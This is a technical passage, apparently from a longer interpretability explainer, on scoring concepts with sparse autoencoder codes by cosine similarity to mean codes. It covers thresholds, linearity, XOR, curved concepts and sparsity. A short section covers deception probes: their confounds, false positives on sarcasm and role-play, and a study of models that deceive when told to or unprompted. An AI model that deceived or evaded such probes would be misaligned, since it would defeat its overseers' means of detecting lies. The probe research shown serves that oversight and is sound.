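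| Score | Medical text (3, 0, 3, 0) | Sports report (0, 0, 3, 1) | Informal medical text (3, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with $\mu^+$ | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Cosine with $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ | 0.34 | −0.23 | 0.49 |
| Difference of cosines | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| Cosine with $\mu^+$, overall mean subtracted from both | 0.47 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with $\mu^+$, rarity weights on both | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

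Yang and colleagues used rarity weights to match items across formal systems, such as a theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4 and the same theorem in Metamath. They averaged the SAE codes of each item's tokens and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity. Unweighted codes from Gemma-2-9B did worse than the model's dense activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and were at most 0.012 better in the other three. Weighted codes beat dense activations on every task. For Lean 4 to Metamath, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match) was 0.21 with dense activations, 0.10 with unweighted codes and 0.66 with weighted codes. The same weights on a random dictionary of equal width and sparsity reached 0.15, so the gain depends on the latents that the SAE learned.

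Dense activations have a similar problem, since much of their length lies along directions common to all inputs. Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean of the dense activations and removing the direction in which they varied most. This raised the score for matching Russian terms to English ones from 0.64 to 0.75, close to the 0.77 that the weighted codes scored. The changes did not help on code, formal mathematics or tables.

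These experiments compare pairs of items rather than an input with a concept's mean code, but they show that plain cosine similarity can perform worse on codes than on activations. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives an example of how weighting changes the ranking of latents. In an SAE trained on text embeddings, a latent for "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" ranked above more specific ones. After the latents were weighted by rarity, one for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 ranked first.

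Rarity weights ignore the labels, so they can also remove useful evidence. If a latent fires on every text, but more strongly on medical ones, its weight is zero. Subtracting a mean instead keeps that difference in strength.

### Setting a threshold

To choose $t$, the analyst scores labelled examples that were not used to compute the direction and picks the threshold that works best on them, for instance the one with the highest F1. When false alarms must be rare, the analyst can instead choose the threshold that only 1% of negatives exceed and measure the share of positives that still pass. Tyagi and Heimersheim report this share alongside AUROC. Estimating it requires many negatives, because with only 100 of them a single unusual example determines the threshold. Measuring final performance requires another held-out set.

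The examples that went into the mean are unsuitable for this purpose because each one pulls the mean toward itself. Suppose that all codes have length 1 and that any two positive examples have a cosine of $r$. The cosine with the mean of $N$ positives is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)r}{N}} \;\text{ for an example in the mean,} \qquad \frac{r}{\sqrt{(1 + (N-1)r)/N}} \;\text{ for a new one.}$$

For $N = 4$ and $r = 0.09$, the cosine similarity is 0.56 for the original examples and 0.16 for the new one. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all four original examples and miss the new one. As $N$ increases, both similarities approach $\sqrt{r}$.

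This limit also explains why a threshold that works for one concept may fail for another. If a concept's examples activate mostly the same latents and $r = 0.64$, a typical positive scores 0.8. If the examples are more varied and $r = 0.09$, a typical positive scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would accept typical positives for the first concept but reject them for the second, even if both directions separate positives from negatives perfectly. The negatives' scores also vary, depending on how many latents they share with the positives. Each concept, layer and SAE therefore needs its own threshold.

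The difference of cosines is zero when the input is at equal angles to both means. Zero is a reasonable default threshold when there is no data to set one. But if the positives vary more than the negatives, their cosines with their own mean are lower, and a threshold of zero will reject too many of them.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) estimates a cutoff for each concept without labels by splitting the concept's activation values into two clusters, with as little variation as possible within each, and using the boundary between them. A cutoff of zero was unreliable because noise produced many small non-zero values. One could apply the same procedure to cosines, but it works well only if the scores form two distinct groups, which is unlikely for a rare concept.

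The choice of threshold also depends on how common the concept is. A threshold chosen on balanced data is usually too low for a rare concept. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. If half of the inputs are positive, about 95% of the accepted inputs are correct. If only 1% are positive, about 15% are correct, and F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.26. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, therefore reports F1 with both 50% and about 1% positives.

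### What cosine discards

Multiplying a code by any positive number leaves its cosine unchanged. The codes (3, 0, 3, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) both score 0.86 against $\mu^+$, although the second is one-tenth as large.

This is useful when the magnitude of a code depends on something unrelated to the concept, such as the length of a text under sum pooling. A long sports report with the code (0, 0, 6, 2) has a dot product of 18 with $\mu^+$, more than the medical text's 15, but its cosine is still 0.69. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports a related result for sparse image codes that did not come from an SAE. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest labelled image improved most when it used cosine instead of Euclidean distance, which suggests that the magnitude of the codes was unstable. It still did worse with sparse codes than with raw pixels.

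Cosine similarity loses the most information about concepts that are a matter of degree, such as how toxic a comment is. Choi and Lim compared the strength of individual SAE latents with how well each image matched the name of the concept, as measured by the image–text model CLIP. The correlation averaged 0.71 over six datasets. Dividing by the length of the code removes some of the information in these strengths.

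Cosine similarity still depends on how strong a concept is relative to everything else in the input. As the clinical-terms latent rises from 1 to 3 to 6 in a text whose formal-English latent stays at 3, the cosine with $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ rises from 0.15 to 0.34 to 0.43. A long report on many subjects that includes a paragraph about medicine will therefore score lower than that paragraph alone, at least with mean or sum pooling.

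Very weak codes need special care. If the only active latent is clinical terms at 0.01, perhaps from noise, the cosine is 0.49, the same as for the informal medical text. A code of all zeros has no cosine at all, because its length is zero. The analyst can treat codes below a minimum length as negative, or use the length as a second input to the classifier. (Some methods go further than cosine and compare only which latents are active, ignoring their values.)

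Cosine similarity ignores the scale of the code, but it can still depend on the scale of the activation. With JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5 and no encoder bias, the values 3.0 and 0.4 before $\sigma$ become the code (3.0, 0). Doubling the activation doubles these values to 6.0 and 0.8. Both now exceed the threshold, so the code becomes (6.0, 0.8), which points in a different direction from (3.0, 0).

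### Comparing codes or decoded activations

Cosine in code space treats latents as perpendicular axes. Two inputs with no active latents in common have a cosine of 0, even if those latents have nearly identical decoder directions. Decoding both vectors first takes the overlap into account. Leaving out the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, the cosine between the decoded vectors is

$$\frac{(W_{\text{dec}}z)^\top (W_{\text{dec}}v)}{\lVert W_{\text{dec}}z \rVert\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}v \rVert} = \frac{z^\top K v}{\sqrt{z^\top K z}\,\sqrt{v^\top K v}}, \qquad K = W_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}.$$

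The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of decoder directions $i$ and $j$. If every decoder direction has length 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are the cosines of the angles between directions. The two scores would be identical if all the directions were perpendicular to each other, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions.

Suppose the directions of the clinical-terms and hospitals latents have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs of directions in the worked example are perpendicular. The medical text activates clinical terms but not hospitals. Its clinical-terms activation now also counts partly toward hospitals, which raises its score against $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ from 0.34 to 0.48. The sports report's score rises from −0.23 to −0.20.

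*The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for finding similar items in a recommender catalogue of about 100 million. Each 768-dimensional vector was compressed into a code with 4,096 entries, 32 of them non-zero. Comparing two codes with $k$ non-zero entries takes about $k$ operations in code space and $k^2$ through $K$. The decoded comparison was slower but more accurate. The paper's SAE suits decoding unusually well, because its decoder has no constant term and its training loss is the cosine distance between each vector and its reconstruction. The SAE also allows negative latents.

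Whether to decode concept directions before scoring depends on why the decoder directions overlap. If the SAE has split one concept into several similar latents, the overlap is informative and decoding helps. If the overlap comes from superposition, decoding brings back the interference that the SAE was meant to remove. Decoding also makes the method similar to a dense difference-of-means probe.

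### Relation to other linear classifiers

The cosine rule is one of several classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the latents. These classifiers differ in their weights and in whether the norm of the latent vector affects the score.

| Classifier | Weights on the latents | Does the length of $z$ count? | Does covariance affect the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the mean | $\mu^+$ | Yes | No |
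| Cosine | $\mu^+$ or $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ | No | No |
| Nearest centroid | $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ | Yes | No |
| Linear discriminant analysis | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Fitted to the labels | Yes | Indirectly, through the fit |

The nearest-centroid rule assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer in Euclidean distance. Expanding the squared distances shows that it answers "yes" when

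$$(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\cdot z > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu^+ \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu^- \rVert^2\right),$$

so it is a dot product with the difference of means and a threshold that needs no tuning. In the worked example the threshold is −0.5, and the two texts score 6 and −3.

Linear discriminant analysis also accounts for $\Sigma$, the covariance of the codes within each class. It gives less weight to latents that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, and it avoids counting the same evidence twice. For example, suppose three latents have a variance of 1 and the same difference in means, and two of them have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but none with the third. The difference of means weights all three equally. Linear discriminant analysis divides the weights of the correlated pair by 1.9, so together they count about as much as the independent latent. But $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate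 in code space. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, it has over two billion distinct entries, and its sample estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than latents, so the analyst must simplify or regularize it. The mean-code rule ignores covariance, so it doesn't require this estimate.

Logistic regression can handle correlated latents without an explicit estimate of $\Sigma$, but with few examples it too needs regularization.

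These classifiers agree under certain conditions:

- Cosine and the dot product give the same decision for a given direction when the threshold is zero, because dividing by a length does not change the sign. They give the same ranking when all codes have the same length.
- The nearest mean by cosine is also the nearest by Euclidean distance when all the class means have the same length.
- Linear discriminant analysis reduces to the nearest centroid when the latents are uncorrelated within each class, all have the same variance, and the classes are equally common.
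- Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression converge on the same weights, given enough data, if each class has a normal distribution and the classes share a covariance. Sparse codes, which are mostly zeros, are far from normal.

Neural collapse is a more extreme case. When a network trains on a classification task well past zero training error, the final activations of each class can collapse onto the class mean, while the means spread out evenly and the classifier's weights line up with them. All of these rules then give the same answer. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, point out that the theory assumes balanced classes and no more classes than dimensions, which large-scale training often violates. They tested how much the length and the constant term matter by replacing the final layer of five image classifiers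 with the cosine to each class's weight vector. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, for example from 82.71% to 82.10%. The weight vectors came from training, so this experiment supports using cosine but does not test averaging.

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested classification by class means on the dense activations of 36 models. They scaled each class mean to length 1 and assigned each input to the class whose mean had the highest dot product with it. This gives the same answer as cosine similarity because the input's length is the same for every class. A linear support vector machine trained on the same data was more accurate by an average of 4.7 points for image models, 6.3 for language models that predict the next token, 8.8 for audio models and 12.1 for language models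 that fill in masked words. Its advantage was between −0.5 and 1.6 points for the three image models trained on labelled ImageNet classes, as expected if their activations had partly collapsed, and between 2.8 and 10 points for self-supervised image models.

Avidan and colleagues also traced the averaging rule's errors to variation within classes. Examples of a class vary partly toward the means of a few similar classes, so some leopards look like jaguars. When the researchers randomly rotated this variation around each class mean in one image model, leaving the means and the amount of variation unchanged, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. The means were therefore far enough apart, and the errors came from the direction of the variation around them. Linear discriminant analysis and trained classifiers can adjust their weights for such variation, but a rule based only on means cannot. Neither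 experiment used SAE codes, so these gaps could differ in size in code space.

### SAEs that use cosine in the encoder

Cosine can also be part of the SAE itself. An ordinary encoder computes a dot product between the activation and a weight vector $w_i$ for each latent, so an activation with a large norm gives high values for many latents. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a poor fit for models that normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it, since those layers see almost nothing of the norm. They replaced the dot product with

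$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a} \cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The exponent $a$ controls how much the norm affects the score. With $a = 0$ the score depends only on the angle, and with $a = 1$ it is a dot product up to a constant factor. Training initializes $a$ at 0 and learns either one value for the whole SAE or a separate value for each latent. The shared exponent settled at about 0.26. The separate exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

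Naihin and Stambler trained these SAEs and a standard one on the model Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents each and nearly identical reconstruction error. They measured how accurately the single best latent could classify inputs on eight tasks. Average accuracy rose from 0.667 with the standard SAE to 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with separate ones. Most of the gain came from latents with no counterpart in the standard SAE. Many of the standard SAE's latents fired mainly on activations with large norms. The gain was smaller when more latents were used to classify (9.4 points with the best five) and on Gemma-2-2B (3.4 points). On sentiment, the standard SAE was 3.5 points more accurate, possibly because the norm carries information about sentiment. The advantage also disappeared in the deep layers of three models with a different kind of normalization.

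An analyst can use cosine similarity in the encoder without using it in the classification rule, or the reverse. The encoder compares an activation with each latent's weight vector to produce the code, and the rule then compares that code with a concept's mean code. Latents that respond to the norm are active regardless of topic, so removing them might also reduce the part that mean codes share. Naihin and Stambler did not test this, because they ran probes on one to five selected latents rather than on mean codes.

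## The assumption that concepts are linear

The mean-code method relies on the linear representation hypothesis twice. The SAE's decoder treats an activation as a weighted sum of directions, and the averaging step treats a single vector as a stand-in for a concept. Under the hypothesis, every activation has the form

$$x = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $f_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ in the input, $d_j$ is the direction in which the network stores that concept, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. These directions belong to the network, and an SAE's decoder directions are at best estimates of them.

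The formula is usually taken to support three claims, which can fail separately:

- A concept has a direction, and a stronger presence of the concept moves the activation further along it.
- Directions add, so the contribution of one concept does not depend on which others are present.
- A projection can read the concept off, meaning that there is a vector $w_j$ for which $w_j \cdot (x - b) \approx f_j$.

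Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines a linear representation by the first two properties and leaves open whether to add the third. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, explain why the third does not follow from the others. Projecting onto $w_i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot (x - b) = \sum_j f_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) + w_i \cdot \varepsilon,$$

so an accurate reading requires $w_i$ to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other concepts. The directions themselves can overlap. If $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, projecting onto $d_1$ gives $f_1 + 0.6 f_2$, which mixes the two concepts, while projecting onto $(1, -0.75)$ gives exactly $f_1$. A dense difference-of-means classifier uses the same vector to represent a concept and to read it, so it cannot avoid this mixing. An SAE learns separate encoder weights for reading, which is one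 reason to compare codes instead of activations.

Garg and colleagues also bound the extra width that linear reading requires. With $m$ concepts, at most $k$ of them present at once, the width must grow at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$, and $k^2 \log m$ is enough. A nonlinear method needs about $k \log\frac{m}{k}$. The lower bound also holds when each concept is a yes-or-no property and the probe only has to classify it.

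Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that any concept found to be nonlinear was not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one concept at a time, for a stated model, layer and dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

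### Why networks might store concepts linearly

One argument for the assumption is that linearly stored concepts take fewer parameters to decode. Each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a single neuron can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a network with a more complex code would have to use parameters in later layers to decode it. This suggests that training favors linear storage for concepts that later layers need separately. The argument does not apply to concepts that no later layer uses, and it allows for exceptions where linear storage saves few parameters.

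A more formal argument starts from the last layer of a language model. The model gives each possible next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(x \cdot u_y)$, where $u_y$ is a vector of weights for that token. For any two tokens,

$$\log \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_0)} = x \cdot (u_{y_1} - u_{y_0}).$$

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore exactly linear in the final activation, and so is any concept that amounts to a choice between such tokens.

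Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extend this to concepts that are not themselves tokens. They assume that discrete hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token, and that training has made the model's predictions exact. They then show that the final activation is approximately $A\,[\log p(c_i \mid \text{context})]_i + b$, a linear function of the log-probabilities of every possible combination of concepts. The proof needs four further conditions:

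- The output vectors of some set of "anchor" tokens are diverse enough to span the activation space.
- The likely concepts differ very little from one anchor token to another.
- Given the context, switching between anchor tokens also changes the log-probabilities of the concepts very little.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.

Liu, Gong and their co-authors regard these conditions as mild. The second looks demanding because a word like "hospital" changes the likely topic a great deal. It has to hold only for the anchor tokens, but a layer with 4,096 entries needs 4,097 of them.

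These proofs apply only to the last layer, and most of the evidence comes from other layers. Lee and colleagues note that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, while the nonlinear representations found so far are most often in the last layer. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch. How often terms appear together in the training data may also matter. In an experiment that the survey describes, GPT-J and OLMo 7B represented relations linearly when the related terms often appeared together, as countries and capitals do. The experiment found no linear representation for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

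### When averaging isolates a concept

Suppose the formula holds. Averaging it over the positive examples and over the negative examples, and subtracting, cancels $b$ and leaves

$$E[x \mid +] - E[x \mid -] = \sum_j \big(E[f_j \mid +] - E[f_j \mid -]\big)\, d_j,$$

provided that the noise has the same mean in both groups. The labelled concept contributes one term. Every other property whose average strength differs between the groups contributes another, in proportion to the difference. The result points along the concept's own direction only if all the other properties have equal averages in the two groups. Their distributions can differ in other ways.

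Take toxicity as the concept, and suppose that 80% of the toxic comments and 30% of the harmless ones are about politics. Toxicity has strength 1 when present, politics has strength 3, and their directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The average strength of politics differs by $3 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 1.5$, so the difference of means is $d_{\text{tox}} + 1.5\,d_{\text{pol}}$. With $b$ subtracted from each activation, the cosine similarities are:

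| New comment | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|
| Toxic, about politics | 0.96 |
| Harmless, about politics | 0.83 |
| Toxic, about something else | 0.55 |

The harmless political comment scores higher than the toxic comment on another topic. Testing on held-out data with the same mix of topics would largely miss this problem.

The simplest remedy is to balance the data so that politics is equally common in both groups. Another is to take the difference between the groups within each topic and then average over topics. If a unit vector $u$ for the unwanted property is available, it can also be removed from the direction $v$ by taking $v - (v \cdot u)\,u$, though this removes part of the concept too if the two directions overlap. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used this last method on two directions for deception, one from cases where a model was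 told to deceive and one from cases where it deceived unprompted. Projecting out the direction that separates the two settings made the deception directions more similar, so part of their difference came from the setting.

Text length is a harder confound to notice. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines a measure that uses the cosine similarity of dense text embeddings to compare trends in two groups of Reddit comments. With one embedding model, simulated comments with the real lengths but no differences in content reproduced 78% of the observed effect. Subtracting the mean embedding did not reliably fix this. In a simulation where one group's comments became 30% shorter, it removed the false effect for that model but created a small false effect in the opposite direction for two others. The experiment does not use concept directions, but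 a length difference between positive and negative examples would affect a direction in the same way.

Confounding may explain some false positives from deception probes. Peng and colleagues tested existing probes, which were trained on dense activations, on honest text that resembles deception. The text included sarcasm, games with the rule "wrong answers only", characters such as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, and deceptive lines that the model merely recited or translated. The probes often flagged this text, as would be expected if the groups in their training data differed in falsehood or role-play as well as in intent to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tries to prevent this confounding by building its training set from elementary facts on three topics, each in three equally weighted formats.

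In code space, confounds affect the mean in the same way, but they are easier to see. A political confound appears as large entries for political latents, like the beach latents in Choi and Lim's mean code for sea turtles. An analyst can look up these latents and set their entries to zero, but only if the confound has recognizable latents.

### Linear in activations or linear in codes

A concept can be linear in the codes without being linear in the activations, because the encoder is nonlinear. In a minimal example, the activation has a single entry $x$ and the SAE has two latents, $z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $z_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The concept is "far from zero", defined here as $|x| > 2$. No single threshold on $x$ can detect it, since there are positive examples on both sides of zero. But $z_1 + z_2 = |x|$, so the linear rule $z_1 + z_2 > 2$ on the codes classifies every input correctly.

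More generally, a weighted sum of ReLU latents is a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the SAE has fixed the first set of weights and the labels determine only the second. Such a network can draw curved or broken boundaries in activation space. Nothing is lost in the other direction except what the SAE fails to reconstruct, because any linear function of the rebuilt activation is also linear in the code:

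$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + (W_{\text{dec}}^\top w) \cdot z.$$

Good results from a classifier on codes are therefore weak evidence that the concept is linear in the network itself.

The cosine rule cannot use all of this extra flexibility. Suppose the positives are 3 and −3 and the negatives are 1 and −1. The mean activation is 0 in both groups, so the dense difference of means is zero and gives no direction. The mean codes are $\mu^+ = (1.5, 1.5)$ and $\mu^- = (0.5, 0.5)$, and their difference does give a direction, $(1, 1)$. But the code is $(x, 0)$ when $x > 0$ and $(0, |x|)$ when $x < 0$, and the cosine of either with $(1, 1)$ is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, whatever the size of $x$. All inputs therefore get the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5. The direction is right, but the cosine ignores magnitude, which is the only thing that distinguishes the groups. A dot product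 with the same direction gives $|x|$ and separates them perfectly.

The failure is less complete when other latents are active. With a third latent that always has the value 1, the difference of mean codes becomes $(1, 1, 0)$. The cosine is then 0.50 for the negatives and 0.67 for the positives, because it now depends on how large the other latents are relative to the constant one. A dot product or the nearest-centroid rule is still safer if the concept depends on an absolute level.

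### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them is present, is the standard example of a concept that no linear rule can detect from the two properties alone. Suppose each property has strength 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The positives are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negatives are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero. The best linear rule classifies three of the four combinations correctly, for instance by labeling a combination positive when at least one property is present.

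In code space the result depends on which latents the SAE has learned:

| Properties present | One latent per property | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second only | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |

With one latent per combination, the cosine is 0.58 for both kinds of positive input and −0.58 when both properties are present. When neither is present, the code is all zeros and needs a separate rule. An SAE's training loss can be lower with such latents if the two properties often occur together, because one active latent then replaces two.

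Whether a concept is an XOR can depend on how one describes it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so the same information was linear under one set of labels and nonlinear under the other. Someone who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

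*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online post and discussion, reports a more puzzling result. The experiment put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of about 1,500 statements on the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones. A logistic regression probe on the dense activations of LLaMA-2-13B predicted almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word *not*" was true. This combination has no obvious use in the model. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a simple "or" achieves, so the signal seems to come from what the model learned.

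One commenter got a weaker result with another model and Amazon reviews. Probes for the individual properties exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, no better than predicting "or" would give. Another commenter objected that the training and test sets in the original experiment were not independent, and the experimenter agreed. That dependence could explain some accuracies below 50%, but it does not obviously explain the near-perfect ones.

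Interference offers one explanation. Suppose the network stores the first property slightly differently when the second is also present:

$$x = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_1 f_2\,\delta.$$

The product $f_1 f_2$ is 0 for all the positives and averages 0.5 over the negatives, so the difference of means is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta$. This recovers the direction of the small vector $\delta$ exactly, even though the network may never use it. The XOR is linearly readable here because the directions do not add perfectly. A successful probe is therefore evidence for the third claim of the hypothesis but not for the second.

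Probes can also mislead by combining simpler features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a model that stores "red" and "triangle" as two directions. A linear probe on their sum can detect red triangles, although the model has no separate feature for them. Similarly, a nonlinear probe may succeed where linear ones fail because it combines simpler linear features itself, so its success doesn't prove that the concept is nonlinear.

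### Days, temperatures and other curved concepts

Some concepts have many values that form a sequence or a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They clustered the decoder directions of an SAE, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and inspected the resulting shapes. Moving an activation along the circle changed the model's answers to calendar arithmetic accordingly.

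A direction can detect a single day even when the days of the week lie on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the difference between Wednesday and the mean of the other days points from the centre of the circle towards Wednesday. The cosine between this direction and each day's position, measured from the centre, is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. Because a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, a threshold can also isolate neighbouring days such as the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

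Curvature can make a concept easier to classify. If a network stored temperature along a straight line, no single threshold could separate mild weather from both cold and hot, because mild would lie between them. If the line were bent into a half-circle, mild weather would be at the top of the arch, and a threshold along the upward direction could separate it from both.

The most detailed evidence on how SAEs handle such concepts comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, here one with far fewer dimensions than the activation space.) They filled sentence templates with different days, temperatures, years, colours and other values, and examined the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, revealed smooth shapes in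 which similar values lay close together. Colours, for example, formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, also changed the model's output smoothly.

Bhalla and colleagues replace each term $f_j d_j$ in the linear formula with a point on a manifold, so that an activation is a sum of such points. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray from the origin. They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved concept:

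- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold and is active for every value.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, with almost no overlap.
- In dilution, the latents overlap, and there are more of them than the manifold's dimensions require.

The researchers first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data made by summing points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. SAEs with about four active latents came closest to capturing the shapes. SAEs with fewer active latents shattered the shapes, and those with more diluted them.

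They then trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of text, with 64 to 256 active latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in Llama's activations. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance stopped rising only after they had added many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, so they classify these SAEs as diluted. In most of the SAEs, some latents for calendar years tracked the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature curve.

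This evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the templates vary one concept at a time, which makes smooth shapes easier to find than in ordinary text. Bhalla and colleagues treat the strict mathematical sense of "manifold" as a working assumption. The dilution result is more robust because it is an average over several concepts and SAE designs.

Splitting a curve among latents has advantages and drawbacks for classification. In the extreme case of one latent per day, Monday, Wednesday and Friday become separable from the other days. The difference between the two groups' mean codes is positive on the first three latents and negative on the other four, which gives cosines of 0.44 and −0.33. But any two different days have a cosine of 0, so the codes no longer show that Tuesday is closer to Monday than to Friday. Examples of a broad concept also get low scores. The mean code for "names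 a day of the week" is spread over seven latents, and each new example activates only one of them, so its cosine with the mean is $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$.

Comparing decoded vectors, as in the previous section, may not restore the lost similarity. Bhalla and colleagues tried to group nine latents by concept, three each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity between decoder directions failed to group them correctly, while measures of which latents fire together worked better. The test was small, but it suggests that latents on the same curve need not have similar directions.

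Other kinds of autoencoder can represent curves more directly. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, which they present as an initial step, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use latents of the form $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$, where $l$ and $r$ are learned vectors. For the one-entry activation above, $l = r = 1$ gives $x^2$, so a single latent detects whether $x$ is far from zero. Sums of these latents can describe circles and other quadratic surfaces, and one group of latents their autoencoder learned arranges the first digits of years in a circle.

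### Directions that are not the model's own units

Anthropic responded to the discovery of circular features by arguing that they need not undermine probing. Each point on a curved feature defines a ray from the origin, and each ray has a fixed meaning, such as "Wednesday". A single property chosen in advance therefore still corresponds to a direction. This assumes that the feature as a whole combines with others by addition and scales with intensity. It also assumes that the property corresponds to one place on the curve, which excludes properties such as "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

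Classification requires a direction that separates positive from negative examples at one layer on the relevant data, which can be tested directly on held-out examples. It does not require all concepts to be linear, or the chosen concept to be one of the network's basic parts.

Under this reply, the direction has no special status. Anthropic notes that a curved feature contains infinitely many such rays, none of them privileged, so finding one for "Wednesday" does not show that the network has a separate unit for Wednesday. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges the stronger view that every mechanism in a model is built from directions with specific functions, which a classifier's accuracy can neither confirm nor rule out.

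Finding a direction that separates two groups of inputs also does not show that the network uses it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that two groups can be perfectly separable at one layer while a later layer maps them to the same output, for example by multiplying the difference by zero. They also argue that a network of ReLU neurons can use a distinction only if the groups are linearly separable at some layer. That part of their proof is less convincing because it assumes that a single neuron fires for one group and never for the other, whereas a network could rely on a pattern across several neurons. Lee and colleagues treat "a linear probe can decode this concept" and "the model uses this representation" as separate hypotheses, and only an intervention on the activations can test the second.

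## The assumption that concepts are sparse

The claim that an SAE represents concepts sparsely can mean three things:

- **Per-input sparsity:** each input activates few latents.
- **Concept sparsity:** a few latents are enough to cover all the examples of a concept.
- **Recurrence:** the same latents fire on most of a concept's examples.

SAE training enforces only per-input sparsity, through a sparsity penalty or TopK, but the averaging method needs recurrence, meaning that the same latents fire on many of a concept's examples. Suppose a concept has sixteen equally common subtypes, each with its own latent. It has per-input sparsity and concept sparsity, since few latents represent it, but it lacks recurrence because each latent fires on only a sixteenth of the examples.

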